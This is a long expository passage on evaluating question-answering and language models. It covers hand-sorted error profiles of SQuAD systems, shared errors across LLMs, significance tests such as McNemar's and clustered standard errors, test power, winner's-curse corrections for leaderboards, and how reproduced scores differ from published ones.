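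DrQA's most common error category was paraphrase. Wadhwa and colleagues link this to one of its hand-built features, which marks whether a passage word also appears in the question. This feature doesn't help when the question uses different words. DocQA made many boundary errors, usually by giving answers that were too short. All the systems gave many soft-correct answers, which are a problem with the reference answers more than with the systems.

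These profiles would be useful if they proved reliable. A system that fails on paraphrases, for example, is a poor choice for people who don't know the vocabulary of the documents they are searching.

### How well the profiles hold up

A sample of 100 errors covers only about 3% of the roughly 3,400 that BiDAF made. If a category accounts for 15% of the sample, its true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 23%. Two systems with shares near 15% would have to differ by roughly 10 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, and the difference would have to be somewhat greater for larger categories. Many of the differences between the systems' error profiles are probably smaller than that.

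The architectural explanations are weaker still. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that R-Net makes fewer boundary errors because it compares the passage with itself, which lets it gather evidence for a better span. But DocQA does this too, and it makes many boundary errors. The explanation for DrQA has a similar problem, because DrQA has not only a feature for identical words but also one that matches passage words with similar words in the question. Connecting a type of error with a component would require an ablation, which means training the same network with and without that component and comparing the errors. Wadhwa and colleagues didn't do this, and they leave the search for root causes to future work.

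The error categories also overlap. "Acura, Lexus and Infiniti" is classed as confusion between entities of the same type, but it contains the correct answer, so it also fits the definition of a span that is too long. Another person sorting the same answers could reasonably get a different error profile.

Pugaliya and colleagues, from the same university, repeated the exercise a year later with four other systems. They read only answers that were completely wrong, so most boundary errors never entered the sample. QANet is a network that combines convolutions with attention, and DS-QA first filters out irrelevant paragraphs; BERT and CSM are the systems that appeared earlier in the comparison on HotpotQA. On SQuAD, the most common types of error were:

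| Type of error (% of 100 wrong answers) | QANet | BERT | CSM | DS-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No visible logic ("random guess") | 28 | 16 | 26 | 35 |
| Wrong entity of the right type | 30 | 34 | 24 | 39 |
| Irrelevant sentence that shares words with the question | 20 | 22 | 10 | 7 |
| Words copied from the question | 4 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

Some of these differences are too large for sampling to explain. BERT's share of random guesses is less than half that of DS-QA. CSM copied words from the question ten times and BERT never did, which makes sense because CSM writes its answers with a mechanism that can copy words and gives repeated words extra weight. BERT has a higher share of wrong-entity errors than CSM, but that doesn't have to mean it makes more of them, because it misses far fewer questions (18.75% compared with 42.10%).

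Pugaliya and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to the whole development set, using features of each question to predict whether a system would get an exact match. This avoids small samples and subjective labels, and it takes the systems' correct answers into account. For all four systems, "when", "who" and "how many" questions were easier than others. For "when" questions, the odds of an exact match were between 2.9 and 4.1 times as high, with the other features held constant. On these features, the systems looked more alike across all questions than the hand-sorted errors had suggested.

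### Testing an explanation

In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) reviewed ten published error analyses, including that of Wadhwa and colleagues, and found that they relied on 50 to 200 hand-sorted errors, 85.5 on average. Their tool of the same name addresses three weaknesses of this practice. The user defines a type of error with a precise query instead of a label. The tool applies the query to every question, including those the system got right. It can then edit the text automatically to test whether the suspected cause is the real one.

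The main example is the idea that BiDAF identifies the type of entity a question asks for, such as a person, date or number, but picks the wrong one when the passage contains several of that type. Four of the ten specialists in the user study had suggested this independently. The query selects questions where the reference answer is an entity, the passage contains others of the same type, and BiDAF's answer has the right type but shares no words with the reference. It found 192 such cases, or 5.7% of BiDAF's errors.

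BiDAF's exact match was 80% on questions whose answer is an entity, and 79% when the passage contained another entity of the same type, so these distractors barely lowered its accuracy. An analyst who looked only at the errors would miss the many questions BiDAF answered correctly despite a distractor, and would wrongly conclude that the theory about distractors was right.

Wu and colleagues then replaced each distracting answer in the 192 passages with a meaningless "#" and ran BiDAF again. BiDAF gave the right answer in 91 cases, switched to another wrong answer in 56, almost always another entity of the same type, and selected the same place in the text, including the "#", in 45. So the distractor was responsible for about half of the errors that the theory seemed to explain, or less than 3% of all of BiDAF's errors.

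The way BiDAF splits text into words was also a weak explanation for the errors. Its software sometimes treats a range of years such as "1641-1679" as a single word, so the system can't select "1679" alone. But when Wu and colleagues put spaces around the dashes in 13 such passages, only four of BiDAF's answers became correct.

The user study also tested how well ten people who had worked on reading-comprehension systems could reproduce someone else's error categories. Each read the description of boundary errors in the original BiDAF paper, which was based on 50 hand-sorted errors, and wrote a query to find all such errors. The queries covered from 13.8% to 45.2% of BiDAF's errors. One participant accepted spans up to two words off at either end, while another required an F1 above 0.7. On average, participants rated the accuracy of their own version at 4.8 out of 5.

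This disagreement is larger than most of the differences between systems in the hand-sorted profiles. It affects labels like "paraphrase" more than the boundary categories "too long" and "too short", which Wadhwa and colleagues define by whether one span contains the other. Some participants in the study by Wu and colleagues took "paraphrase" to mean that the question rephrases the passage, while others took it to mean that the answer rephrases the reference.

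Some participants worried that Errudite's automatic edits might have side effects, and replacing a name with "#" does produce odd text. Errudite can show that a feature of the passage causes an error, but linking the error to a component of the network still requires an ablation.

More recent tools use a language model to sort errors. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), a model examines each wrong answer and writes a short label for the first major mistake, and these labels form the basis of broader categories. This removes the limit on sample size, but another analyst, human or machine, might still draw the categories differently. A label for the first visible mistake is also still a guess about its cause until somebody tests it.

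### Shared errors among language models

BiDAF, R-Net, DrQA and DocQA make many of the same errors, unsurprisingly, since they were all trained on the same questions. Today's language models come from companies that use different data and methods, so one might expect their errors to vary more.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models often make the same mistakes. The study used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. The questions test general and specialist knowledge and do not come with a passage. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, averaged over all pairs. Random choices among the wrong options would give 12.7% and 33%.

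This measure is stricter than the overlap in the SQuAD study, which counts two different wrong answers as a shared error. But two models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong options tempting, so two models that answer incorrectly will often choose the same option, even if they have nothing else in common.

Some of the similarity comes from models having the same developer or base architecture. On the first leaderboard, with other features held constant, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. But accuracy also predicted agreement, even between models from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both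 missed, although neither company has publicly described a connection between them.

Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a better measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). Error consistency treats any two wrong answers as agreement, so two models that were always wrong in different ways would seem identical. CAPA counts agreement only when the models choose the same option. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions and choose the same option 80% of the time. Independent models would both be right on 49% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on another 3% (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3), or 52% in total. CAPA is then (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.58. The full version replaces each model's choice with the probabilities it assigns to all the options, so two models still count as similar if they narrowly prefer different options.

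Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both benchmarks, and harder questions accounted for little of this trend. Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' answers without a reference answer. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after accounting for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family passed 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% to 41%).

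Results from 2026 that involve reading are broadly in line with this. *FinGREAT* (2026) tests 44 models on classifying financial passages. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each made 35 errors on 483 passages. They had 27 errors in common, compared with the two or three expected if their errors were independent, and on 16 passages exactly one of them was wrong. Their error consistency was about 0.75, higher than for any of the SQuAD pairs, though the figure is rough because there were so few errors. Even so, only two passages were misclassified by all 44 models.

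Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The models had similar error rates, between 28% and 36%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The nine models are therefore worth 2.2 independent votes, by the standard formula k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × correlation), where k is the number of models.

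The same calculation for the four SQuAD networks, whose errors have an average correlation of 0.56, gives about 1.5. By this measure, the 2018 networks were less independent than Kohli's nine language models. The two tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but shared training data and annotation habits could well explain the difference. More accurate language models may be growing more alike, as Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found, but not every pair need be more alike than the systems on an old leaderboard.

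Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the overlap of two systems' errors as a sum:

overlap = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. For BiDAF and DrQA, the first term is 11.0 points and the second is 11.6, which add up to the 22.56% in the overlap table. If the errors were uncorrelated, about half of the shared errors would remain.

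Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims. They trained a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity, then counted how often two models both accepted a false claim. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the rate of shared errors was only slightly lower for models from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with a different kind of classifier it was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring the overlap between two candidate models is more informative than looking at who made them.

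The question format also affects how often every model fails the same question. Chen gave language models 79 science questions, first with answer options and then without. At least one model answered each question correctly when options were given, but no model could answer ten of the questions without them. Part of the reason is that models can guess among options, and in a large group at least one will nearly always guess right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined about 12,000 questions with up to ten options and found 160 that all 37 models got wrong. On some of these, every model chose the same wrong option, which could also indicate an error in the answer key. Shared failures are therefore likely to be more common in reading tests where models write their own answers than the multiple-choice figures suggest.

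### Errors that repeat when a definition is missing

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, studied one cause of shared reading errors. Contracts and manuals often give an ordinary word a special meaning and define it in only one place. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit, and a separate clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model that sees only that clause will probably answer that the distributor must report any confusingly similar name, which is a sensible reading of the clause but wrong under the contract.

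For the main experiment, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Some terms were common words with a new meaning, some were invented words, and some kept their usual meaning. The models answered four-option questions about passages that used these terms, with and without the definitions. Without them, the error rates on 456 questions were:

| Type of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
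|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Familiar words caused more errors than words the models had never seen, presumably because an unknown word has no earlier meaning to confuse with the correct one. The errors were also persistent. On a larger set of 761 questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 wrong. When Wu and Xiao asked each question ten more times, with some randomness in the answers, it repeated its wrong answer all ten times on 93 of them. Taking the majority of the ten answers corrected only 38% of the original errors. For redefined common words, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones.

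Adding a second model is not much of a safeguard against errors either. DeepSeek V4 Flash made 78% of the errors that GPT-6 Astra made, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent. Their error consistency is about 0.5, close to that of BiDAF and DrQA. DeepSeek also made many errors that GPT-6 Astra avoided, so the shared errors are a smaller share of DeepSeek's total.

The study's main weakness is that a language model drafted both the questions and their answer keys. Two other models checked 20 questions from each source. Both supported the key on 18 of the invented-vocabulary questions, but on only three of the questions from Reddit communities and five of those about a cryptocurrency exchange. If a key is wrong, every model that reads the passage correctly is marked wrong on that question, so the high overlaps on the last two sources (70% and 94%) are weak evidence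 of shared misreading. Wu and Xiao treat both sources as exploratory. SQuAD's soft-correct answers have the same effect on a smaller scale, because if several systems return the more natural span, exact match counts it as a shared error.

Adding the original definition fixed most of the errors with the invented vocabularies and raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 70% to 97%. When the model had to write its own definition from general knowledge, accuracy only reached 71%. Real contracts were harder. With the definitions, GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 84.0% on 1,500 questions. It corrected 163 of its 320 errors but got 83 questions wrong it had previously answered correctly. Some definitions refer to other parts of the document, and in one case the answer depended on a blacked-out exhibit.

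## When a gap between two scores is more than chance

Wadhwa and colleagues trained their own copies of BiDAF and DrQA. On the SQuAD development set, their BiDAF answered 176 more questions correctly than their DrQA, a lead of 1.67 percentage points. If crowdworkers had written a different set of 10,570 questions about other Wikipedia articles, the lead would have been different, and DrQA might have scored higher. Statistical tests estimate how likely chance alone is to produce a lead this large.

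The questions in a test can be treated as a random sample of all the questions it could have contained. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Evan Miller, 2024) applies this idea to language models. (He is not one of the Miller and colleagues behind the "11 kids" example.) A system's true score is its average over all those possible questions, and its test score is an estimate of that average. The idea fits SQuAD fairly well because the Stanford team drew the articles at random, but the true score covers only questions of the same kind.

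### The standard error of a score

The *standard error* is the typical distance between a test score and the true score. For exact match, where every question counts as 0 or 1, it depends only on the score p (as a fraction) and the number of questions n:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For BiDAF, p is 0.6767 and n is 10,570, so the standard error is 0.0045, or 0.45 points. DrQA's standard error is 0.46 points. A *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of a score, a range that contains the true score in 95% of such tests. The interval is 66.8 to 68.6 for BiDAF and 65.1 to 66.9 for DrQA.

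An F1 score can be a fraction on a single question, so its standard error is the standard deviation of the per-question scores divided by √n. The formula √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the mean score, assumes every question scores 0 or 1 and tends to overstate the error for F1. Evan Miller found that Meta had used it for F1 scores in its report on the Llama 3 models. For SQuAD systems on 7,938 new Wikipedia questions, John Miller and colleagues got 95% intervals of about ±0.6 of an F1 point.

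### From two scores to one difference

BiDAF's and DrQA's intervals overlap slightly, so it is tempting to conclude that the lead could be luck. But overlapping intervals are a poor test, because the two scores are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions at once. If the systems had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.45² + 0.46²) = 0.65 points

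The lead is 2.6 times its standard error. This ratio is called z, and two equally good systems would reach a z of 2.6 in about one test in 100. By convention, a difference is *significant* if z is above 1.96, which happens by chance in one test in 20.

This unpaired calculation allows for the possibility that one system got an easier set of questions. BiDAF and DrQA answered the same questions, so a paired comparison can rule that out. In the overlap table given earlier, both systems are right or both are wrong on 8,328 questions, which don't help to show which system is better. Of the other 2,242 questions, BiDAF alone is right on 1,209 and DrQA alone on 1,033. If the systems were equally good, each of these questions would be like a coin toss. BiDAF would win about 1,121 of them, with a standard deviation of 24, so its 1,209 wins are 3.7 standard deviations above the expected number. This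 is *McNemar's test*, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, call the standard test for two systems on the same items:

z = (only A right − only B right) ÷ √(only A right + only B right) = 176 ÷ √2,242 = 3.7

In points, the paired standard error is √(0.2121 ÷ 10,570), or 0.45. Chance would produce such a lead about once in 5,000 tests.

The paired error is smaller because the two systems make many of the same errors. The general formula is:

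paired error² = error_A² + error_B² − 2 × correlation × error_A × error_B

The correlation between BiDAF and DrQA is 0.52. The more alike two systems are, the smaller the gap a test can detect. DocQA leads R-Net by 1.48 points, but exactly one of them is right on just 15.58% of questions, so z is 3.9. That is slightly stronger evidence of a real difference than BiDAF's larger lead over DrQA.

A paired comparison requires both systems' answers, which Stanford's table omits. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) examined more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. BiDAF and DrQA fit this rule of thumb well.

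Sometimes the two scores are enough to judge the gap between them. When r-net+ passed the human exact-match score in January 2018, it led by 33 questions out of 9,533. That lead would be significant only if r-net+ and the human answers differed in correctness on at most 283 questions. Each had about 1,700 errors, so more than 1,500 of those errors would have to be on the same questions. That much overlap is hard to believe, so the lead was probably well within the range of chance.

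### Questions that come in groups

These calculations assume that the 10,570 questions are independent, but they come from only 48 articles, about 220 per article. Questions about the same article share a subject, a vocabulary and often a paragraph. If BiDAF happens to process the names in one article better, it gains on many questions at once. McNemar's test therefore probably understates the uncertainty.

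*Clustered standard errors* correct for this. Each question gets a difference d, which is +1 if only BiDAF is right, −1 if only DrQA is right and 0 otherwise. An analyst subtracts the average difference from each d, adds up the results within each article and squares each article's total. Then:

clustered error = √(sum of the squared totals) ÷ n

If the gains and losses within an article are unrelated, they mostly cancel out and the result is close to the ordinary paired error. If they tend to go the same way, the article's total is large, which makes the error large too.

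Evan Miller computed clustered standard errors for the scores of Anthropic's models on two reading tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, clustering roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, it raised the error from 0.46 to 0.51. These figures are for single scores. Clustering often has a smaller effect on the error of the difference between two systems' scores, because a passage that is hard for both systems lowers both scores.

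The published totals aren't enough to compute the clustered standard error for BiDAF and DrQA, but BiDAF's lead would stop being significant if the standard error were 1.9 times as large, or 0.85 points. If the 48 articles had equal numbers of questions, this would take a correlation of only about 0.012 between the score differences on two questions from the same article. By the formula used earlier for independent votes, the 10,570 questions would then be equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones. BiDAF's lead may well be real, but "once in 5,000 tests" overstates the evidence for it.

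Grouping SQuAD questions by article is safer than grouping them by passage, because the Stanford team selected whole articles and then split them into passages, although Evan Miller describes the passages as independently selected. But grouping by article gives 48 groups, which is rather few for a formula that relies on averaging over many.

### Language models that vary their answers

BiDAF gives the same answer every time it reads the same question. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, which adds a second source of error:

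total variance = variance between questions + average variance between answers to one question

Running a model several times on the same test measures only how much its score varies between runs. A small spread can therefore give a false sense of precision, since a different set of questions might have given a quite different score.

Sida Wang works out the consequences for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, for two models that score around 50%:

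| Comparison | Standard error of the difference (points) | Smallest significant gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 | 11 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 | 8 |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Evan Miller calculates that if the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, collecting two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of a score by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

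Miller advises against turning off the randomness in a model's answers. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Without randomness, the model is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the other half. The total variance stays at 1/4, but all of it is now variance between questions, which averaging repeated answers to the same question can't reduce.

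Most evaluators still don't report error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for paired and clustered comparisons. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. The correct ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large, and a factor of 1.9 is enough to make BiDAF's lead over DrQA indistinguishable from chance.

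### What a significant difference means

BiDAF beat DrQA on these 10,570 questions, and no test is needed to establish that. McNemar's test assesses whether this copy of BiDAF would also beat this copy of DrQA on new questions of the same kind. It can't establish that BiDAF's architecture and training procedure are better than DrQA's, so Card and colleagues restrict their analysis to trained models. Comparing the two approaches would require several training runs of each, since scores also vary between runs.

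A statistically significant difference can still be unimportant. LUKE's exact-match score is 1.16 points higher than XLNet's. That is nearly four standard errors by Wang's rule of thumb, so the gap is probably more than chance, but most of it came from how the answers were phrased.

### How large a test set has to be

A test can also miss a real difference. A test's *power* is the probability that it finds a real difference of a given size significant, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Card and colleagues raised this concern with language researchers, who had largely ignored it.

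One of their examples is a test with 500 questions and a new system that is truly 2 points better than the old one. The two systems agree on 90% of the questions. The new system alone should be right on about 30 questions and the old one alone on about 20. With 50 such questions, the new system has to lead by 14 for the difference to be statistically significant, but its expected lead is only 10. The power is about 25%, so the significance test would miss the improvement about three times out of four.

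When such a test does show a significant improvement, the measured gain is usually larger than the true one. A lead of 14 questions is already 2.8 points, and the average significant result would be 1.9 times the true gain. With 2,000 questions, the power rises to nearly 80% and the average significant result falls to 1.1 times the true gain.

For 80% power, the number of independent questions needed is approximately:

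n = 7.85 × (share of questions on which exactly one system is right) ÷ gap²

The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the threshold for significance and 0.84 provides the 80% power. For a gap of one point, or 0.01, the formula gives:

| Exactly one system right | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 21% (as for BiDAF and DrQA) | 16,600 |
| 10% | 7,800 |
| 5% | 3,900 |
| 2.5% | 2,000 |

SQuAD's development set would be too small to reliably detect a one-point gap between systems as different as BiDAF and DrQA, even if its questions were independent. Clustering among questions increases the number of questions needed to detect a gap, and halving the gap quadruples that number.

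By 2020, the best systems on SQuAD 2.0 were much more alike. Card and colleagues estimated that the 8,862 test questions were enough to reliably detect an improvement of 0.56 points over the leader, which implies that one system would be right and the other wrong on about 3.5% of questions. The leader was only 0.146 points, or 13 questions, ahead of the next system. The 0.56-point estimate is rough because it relies on a trend line through 14 earlier records and doesn't allow for clustering.

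The Stanford team also gave Card and colleagues figures on how often each pair of 144 submitted systems agreed. Card and colleagues compared each of 143 submissions with the best system before it. Only 19 had improved enough on the development set for the test-set comparison to have 80% power, and 14 of these were significantly better on the test set. Among the other 124, three were significantly better, and newer submissions beat all three within five days. Few submissions therefore had good evidence of a new record, though this doesn't mean that 124 teams ran poor experiments, since most submissions were worse than the leader at the time.

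### Comparing many systems at once

When many systems are compared, some differences will look significant by chance. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares 12 language models on questions about Indian financial regulations, which makes 66 pairs. If all the models were equally good, about three pairs would still pass the usual 5% threshold, but 36 did. The *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced that to 15 or 16. The differences among the four models behind the leader were not significant.

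Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, turn such comparisons into a range of ranks for each system. They run a paired test between each system and every other system, with a less severe correction for the number of tests. A system's best rank is one more than the number of significantly better systems, and its worst rank is the total number of systems minus the number of significantly worse ones. If three of 20 systems are significantly better and ten are significantly worse, the interval runs from rank 4 to rank 10.

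A common alternative is the *bootstrap*, which draws new tests at random from the existing questions and ranks the systems again on each one. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, the ordinary bootstrap's intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no systems were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. The intervals from paired tests were reliable in both cases, which matters because ties are expected at the top of a mature leaderboard.

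### The winner's curse

The highest score on a leaderboard also tends to overstate the system's ability, even if every system's score is unbiased before ranking. A score depends partly on ability and partly on luck with the questions, and the top system is likely to have had more luck than most. This is called the *winner's curse*, a term from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

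*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) simulates two models whose true scores are 50.0% and 50.5%. On tests of 500 questions, the higher-scoring model got 51.5% on average, but its true score averaged only 50.3%. The worse model scored higher 43% of the time.

Their correction estimates this excess from the leaderboard itself:

1. Draw m questions at random from the N in the test, allowing repeats, and keep every system's result on each question. By default, m is N to the power of 0.9, so a test with 140 questions gives samples of 85.
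2. Rank the systems by their scores on this smaller sample.
3. Take the winner's score on the sample and subtract the same system's score on the full test. The difference is the winner's excess.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the excesses. Multiply the average by √(m ÷ N), because small samples exaggerate luck, and subtract the result from the leader's published score.

The same steps give a correction for second place, third place and so on. Each correction applies to a position in the table, not to a particular system.

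The samples are smaller than the test because the published ranking already includes some luck. In a full-sized sample, a lucky leader tends to keep its advantage, so the procedure underestimates how easily another system could have won. In a smaller sample, chance outweighs small differences, so either of two nearly tied systems can come out ahead. In a simulation based on a real leaderboard, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The ordinary bootstrap reduced this error to 0.46 points, and the smaller samples reduced it to 0.21.

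### Rank intervals and tiers

Xu and colleagues also use these samples to measure how stable the order is. They record each system's rank in every sample and report the range that covers the middle 80% of its ranks. They then group the systems into tiers from the top down. A system joins the current tier if at least one rank falls within both its own range and the ranges of all the tier's members. Otherwise, it starts a new tier.

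On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, two of the 173 systems tied for first place at 79.2%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third system came first in 26.4%. The top tier has 13 systems. The correction for the leaders is 0.9 points, which is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the test's top score during 2025.

Xu and colleagues analysed 14 benchmarks in all. The corrections to the top score range from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceed one point on seven benchmarks. On 12 of the 14, the top tier contains more than one model. Five examples (with rounded scores) are:

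| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench Language | 140 | 81 | 69.81 | 67.91 | 4 |
| LiveBench Instruction Following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 |

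LiveBench Language is probably the nearest of the 14 to a reading-comprehension test like SQuAD, though none of them is one. Its correction of 1.90 points means that the winners of the 85-task samples scored about 2.4 points above their own full-test scores (1.90 ÷ √(85 ÷ 140) ≈ 2.4).

To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random 200 times, ranked the models on one half and scored them on the other. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. On LiveBench Language, it reduced that error from 3.16 to 0.21 but made the scores in second and third place less accurate. The correction reduces the winner's average error much more than it improves any single score. In the simulation, the winner's corrected score was still typically about 1.5 points off.

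### What the correction assumes

The method assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population and that the set of models is fixed. It allows any amount of overlap in which tasks the models pass and fail. The proof also assumes that models fall into groups, with exactly equal true scores within each group and clear gaps between groups, which Xu and colleagues present as a simplification. The correction can subtract too much when the leader is truly far ahead. In a version of the two-model simulation with a 10-point gap, the winner's curse was almost zero, but the method still subtracted 0.18 points.

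The results also depend on the sample size and the coverage of the intervals, which no theory settles. On LiveBench Language, using samples smaller than the default raises the correction from 1.90 points to as much as 4.07. Using intervals that cover 99% of the samples instead of 80% enlarges the top tier from 4 models to 15. The intervals tend to be too wide where models have small true differences, because a smaller sample is noisier than the full test. Xu and colleagues describe them as summaries of the samples, without the guarantee that Neuhof and Benjamini's intervals have.

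Grouped questions are a problem here too. When Xu and colleagues let all tasks from the same software project vary together, the correction on SWE-bench Verified hardly changed, but the top tier shrank from 13 systems to 4. Part of that drop probably comes from the different method, which didn't use smaller samples. On Tau2 Telecom, grouping raised the correction from 0.18 to 1.05 points, but with only three groups, this is only a warning that grouping may matter. An analysis of SQuAD would have to resample whole articles.

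The method doesn't account for errors in the scores that come from generating or judging the answers again, or from training on the test questions. It also doesn't account for the effect of repeated submissions to the same test set, though Miller and colleagues found little sign of this effect on SQuAD.

Halving the winner's curse takes about four times as many tasks. From the SWE-bench Verified results, Xu and colleagues estimate that reducing it to a quarter of a point would take about 10,000 tasks. SQuAD's hidden test sets are nearly that large. If the same estimate held for SQuAD, the winner's curse would still be larger than the 0.146-point gap between the top two systems on SQuAD 2.0 in May 2020.

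## How much the score depends on the code that was run

McNemar's test can show that one trained copy of BiDAF beats one trained copy of DrQA. Somebody else who builds the same two systems may get different scores, and even a different order. How far the results can drift depends on how much of the original they use:

- *Rerunning* means running the stored system again, with the same trained parameters.
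- *Retraining* means taking the developers' released code and training a new copy on the same data.
- *Rewriting* means writing a new program from the description in the paper and training that.

These labels are plain because the technical terms are used inconsistently. Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, compared six sources' definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" and found them incompatible. One of the six, the Association for Computing Machinery, has swapped its definitions of the two words.

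CodaLab stores SQuAD submissions, so Stanford can easily rerun one and expect nearly the same score. A rerun confirms the system's rank on the leaderboard, but it can't show whether a second copy trained the same way would have ranked as high.

### Three sets of SQuAD scores

Wadhwa and colleagues retrained their systems. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, mostly used rewritten versions of the older networks, because they needed programs that would also run on other datasets. They call DrQA "DocumentReader" and DocQA "BiDAF++", but they cite the same papers by Chen and colleagues and by Clark and Gardner. For three of the systems, this gives three exact-match scores on the same 10,570 development questions:

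| System | Published | Retrained by Wadhwa and colleagues | Version used by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocQA | 71.6 | 71.6 | 69.5 |
| DrQA | 69.5 | 66.0 | 69.7 |
| BiDAF | 67.7 | 67.7 | 67.4 |

DrQA ranks second by the published scores, last among the retrained copies and first among the versions that Liu and colleagues used. Its lead over DocQA among those versions is only about 20 questions, which could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the changes in its position relative to BiDAF. BiDAF's retrained copy beat DrQA's by 1.67 points, a significant difference by McNemar's test, yet DrQA leads BiDAF by 1.8 points in the published scores and by 2.3 in those of Liu and colleagues. The test correctly identified a difference between the two retrained copies, but its result was misleading as a comparison of the two designs.

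It is unclear why the retrained DrQA fell 3.5 points short. Wadhwa and colleagues used Facebook's own code and don't discuss the gap. But their BiDAF and DocQA scores match the published ones to the first decimal place, which is closer than one would expect from training runs with new random choices. The released programs may fix those choices in advance.

Retraining and rewriting can also be hard to tell apart. Wadhwa and colleagues used a third party's version of R-Net, which had been changed to make it more efficient, so their R-Net scores are for a rewrite. The DocQA program in the last column had been rewritten for SQuAD 2.0 by another project before Liu and colleagues modified it. Any of these steps could account for the missing 2.1 points.

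Liu and colleagues give both a published and a reproduced score for 15 modelling approaches. Seven of the reproduced scores are higher and eight are lower, with an average difference of about one point and a maximum of 2.1. Differences of this size change the order of close competitors. FusionNet, a network from 2017, led another network, Mnemonic Reader, by 3.2 points in the published scores but trails it by 0.1 in the reproduction. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, drops from second place to fourth. The large gaps remain, though. The weakest of the models first trained on large amounts of general text scores 81.5 and the best of the older networks scores 73.0, a gap too large for any plausible difference between programs to close.

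A program can also contain a design choice that doesn't hurt its score on SQuAD but does on other datasets. DrQA's original code replaces every word missing from a standard vocabulary list with one "unknown" symbol. This does no harm on SQuAD, where nearly all the words are on the list. But a dataset made from CNN articles replaces names with numbered markers, and DrQA's code turned all those markers into the same symbol. The system therefore couldn't tell the candidate answers apart and did no better than a program that always gives the most common answer. Liu and colleagues had to change the code to get a meaningful score.

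Wadhwa and colleagues also tried TriviaQA, a dataset of trivia questions, and couldn't replicate the published results. They blame differences in how they prepared the text and in the training settings.

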